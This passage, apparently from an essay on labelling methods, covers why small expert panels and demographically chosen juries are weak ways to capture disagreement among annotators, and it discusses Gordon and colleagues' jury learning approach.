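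Small expert panels are a problem too, because a few experts cannot represent a profession. If the three psychiatrists who scored mental-health replies were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of all psychiatrists who hold the strictest one's standard for boundaries would run from about 1% to 91%. Having the three score thousands more replies would reveal more about them but not about their colleagues. A panel of three can still show that a disagreement exists. The developer can then ask a much larger group to score a few of the disputed replies, which costs far less than having that group score everything.

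The hardest objection is that someone must choose whose views count. A developer could fill a jury with people who will give the verdict it wants, then present that verdict as the public's. Gordon and colleagues reply that every classifier already reflects some people's views over others', and that under a majority vote the choice depends on who happened to label the data. If the jury's composition is written down, critics can at least see the choice and propose another. Because their method assumes a well-intentioned developer, they also suggest letting the affected community help choose the jury.

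Choosing jurors by group is also risky because people in the same group often disagree. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites evidence that demographics do not fully explain differences between individuals, and demographic details barely helped the contest winners. Jury learning partly addresses this by predicting individuals' labels and showing how each juror compares with the rest of their group. But those predictions can be based on as few as 20 past labels per person, and none of the jurors has seen the case.
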